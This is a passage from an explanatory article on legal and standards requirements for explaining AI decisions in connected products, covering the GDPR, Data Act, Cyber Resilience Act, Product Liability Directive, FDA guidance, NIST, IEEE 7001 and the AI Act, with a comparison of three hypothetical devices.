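The Court held that the company must explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result.

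That suggestion resembles a counterfactual explanation. A SHAP chart may not provide this information, because two models with the same SHAP scores can respond differently to the same change, as in the cold-room example. Faithfulness is also a legal concern, because the company must explain what it actually did.

The credit-scoring company had argued that some of the information was a trade secret. The Court held that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. A national law cannot normally rule out access whenever a trade secret is at stake. A supplier of connected devices therefore can't refuse access simply by calling its model confidential, though the customer has no automatic right to the model's code.

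### Device data, security records and evidence

The Data Act gives the user of a connected product access to the data it generates, if the manufacturer or service provider can readily obtain those data. The user, who can be a resident or a business, can have the data sent to a repair company. The data must come with the metadata needed to interpret them, such as units and timestamps. Since 12 September 2026, manufacturers have had to design new products so that the data are easily accessible, and directly accessible where relevant and technically feasible. Some small manufacturers are exempt.

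With such data, the owner of the storeroom fan could find the gateway's unit error without an explanation of the model. But the Act covers raw and lightly processed data, not information that a company derives through substantial further analysis. SHAP scores and many forecasts probably fall outside it. A company can require safeguards before it discloses trade secrets, and can refuse to disclose them in exceptional cases where serious economic damage is highly likely.

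The Commission proposed changes to both the GDPR and the Data Act in November 2025, in a bill separate from the AI Omnibus. Companies should check whether either law has been amended before relying on its details.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of most connected products. Manufacturers already have to report actively exploited weaknesses and severe incidents, with an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. From 11 December 2027, products must also be able to record relevant security activity, such as access to data or changes to functions, and users must be able to opt out of this recording. These records could show that someone changed a thermostat's settings remotely, but not why its model forecast a cold night.

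The Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers compensation for losses including injury and damage to private property. EU countries must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. If a claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court can also require the manufacturer to present that evidence in an understandable form.

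A manufacturer that fails to disclose the evidence faces a presumption that its product was defective. A court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, when technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant has shown that it is likely. Poor records may therefore hurt the manufacturer more than the claimant. A SHAP chart would be one piece of evidence, and it would be weak if the manufacturer computed it after replacing the model.

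### Transparency guidance for medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Health Canada and the UK's medicines regulator published joint transparency principles for machine-learning medical devices in June 2024. The principles define transparency as clearly communicating information about a device's intended use, development, performance and, when available, logic. Explainability is the part of transparency that concerns how well a person can understand that logic. The principles advise developers to consider everyone who needs the information, including patients, and when they need it during their work or care.

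The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software is more specific. It recommends that labelling state that the device uses AI and describe its inputs, outputs, performance and known limitations. A nurse could learn from such a label that developers had tested a heart monitor on few patients with pacemakers, which a chart of one patient's readings would not show.

Both documents are guidance and create no legal duty to provide SHAP scores. US law gives explanation a more direct role for some software that advises clinicians. Such software can fall outside the definition of a medical device if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. This exception does not cover software that analyses signals from a heart sensor.

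### Voluntary standards

In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets out four properties of an explainable system:

- it gives evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes;
- the intended audience can understand the explanation;
- the explanation accurately reflects how the system reached the output;
- the system operates only in conditions it was designed for and when it has enough confidence in its output.

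A SHAP chart supplies reasons, but it needs testing to check that operators understand it and that it is faithful to the model. It also does little for NIST's fourth principle, knowledge limits, because it does not show that a reading such as the storeroom's is implausible.

IEEE 7001, published by an engineering association, defines levels of transparency for autonomous systems from 0 to 5, with separate scales for users, safety certifiers, accident investigators and other groups. To reach level 3 for users, a system must be able to give a brief, immediate explanation of its latest action on request. At level 4, a user can also ask what the system would do in a given situation. These levels are useful for IoT systems because they concern the behaviour of the whole system, which a SHAP chart alone doesn't explain.

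ISO/IEC TS 6254, an international technical specification from 2025, matches explanation methods to the goals of different groups at each stage of an AI system's life. It helps developers choose a method but does not set a minimum score for explanations.

The NIST principles, IEEE 7001 and the ISO/IEC specification are voluntary unless a contract or law makes one binding. The harmonised standards that support the AI Act are also voluntary, but authorities presume that a system meeting one complies with the legal requirements it covers. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one harmonised standard had appeared by then, on quality management. A provider can use any of the three voluntary documents to design explanations, but following them does not create a presumption of compliance.

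### Three devices compared

The table covers three hypothetical products: a thermostat that learns a household's routine, a medical wearable that warns a nurse about a patient's heart, and a controller that closes valves when it predicts a dangerous pressure surge in a water network. Each is a new model sold in the EU after the relevant rules have started to apply.

| | Thermostat | Medical wearable | Water controller |
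|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk under the AI Act? | Usually not | Usually yes, as a product | Probably yes, as a listed use |
| High-risk duties start | None apply | 2 August 2028 | 2 December 2027 |
| Explanation under Article 86? | No | Usually not | No |
| Information on logic under the GDPR? | Unlikely | If it makes a significant decision about the patient automatically | Only if it makes such a decision about a person |
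| Is a SHAP chart alone enough? | No | No | No |

The thermostat's manufacturer usually has no legal duty to explain why the heating came on. It must provide access to the device's data and meet the security rules, but SHAP explanations satisfy neither requirement. The manufacturer might have to explain the decision if a fault could cause a fire or leave a vulnerable person dangerously cold. Even then, the product would be high-risk only if its safety risks also required an independent assessment. According to the draft guidelines, manufacturers can assess the safety of radio equipment themselves, so a standalone wireless thermostat might not be high-risk, but one built into a gas boiler might be.

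Most software that monitors patients to guide their treatment needs an independent assessment under EU medical-device law. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* confirms that the Omnibus kept medical devices under the AI Act's high-risk rules. A SHAP chart could help a nurse interpret a warning, but the provider would also need logs, instructions and a way for the nurse to override the system. The Commission can relax some of these duties where medical-device law already gives equal protection, and must specify any such cases by August 2027. A fitness watch with no medical purpose would usually fall outside the high-risk rules, but the Cyber Resilience Act would cover it. That Act excludes medical devices, which have their own security requirements.

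The water controller's operator needs a way to override the system and logs that show when it detected the surge and what it did. A SHAP chart would at most explain the predicted pressure. If a closure left a street without water, residents could not demand an explanation under Article 86, and the GDPR would rarely help because the decision was about a pipe rather than a person. If the same company automatically cut off one household because of its smart-meter readings, the household would have a much stronger claim to an explanation under the GDPR.
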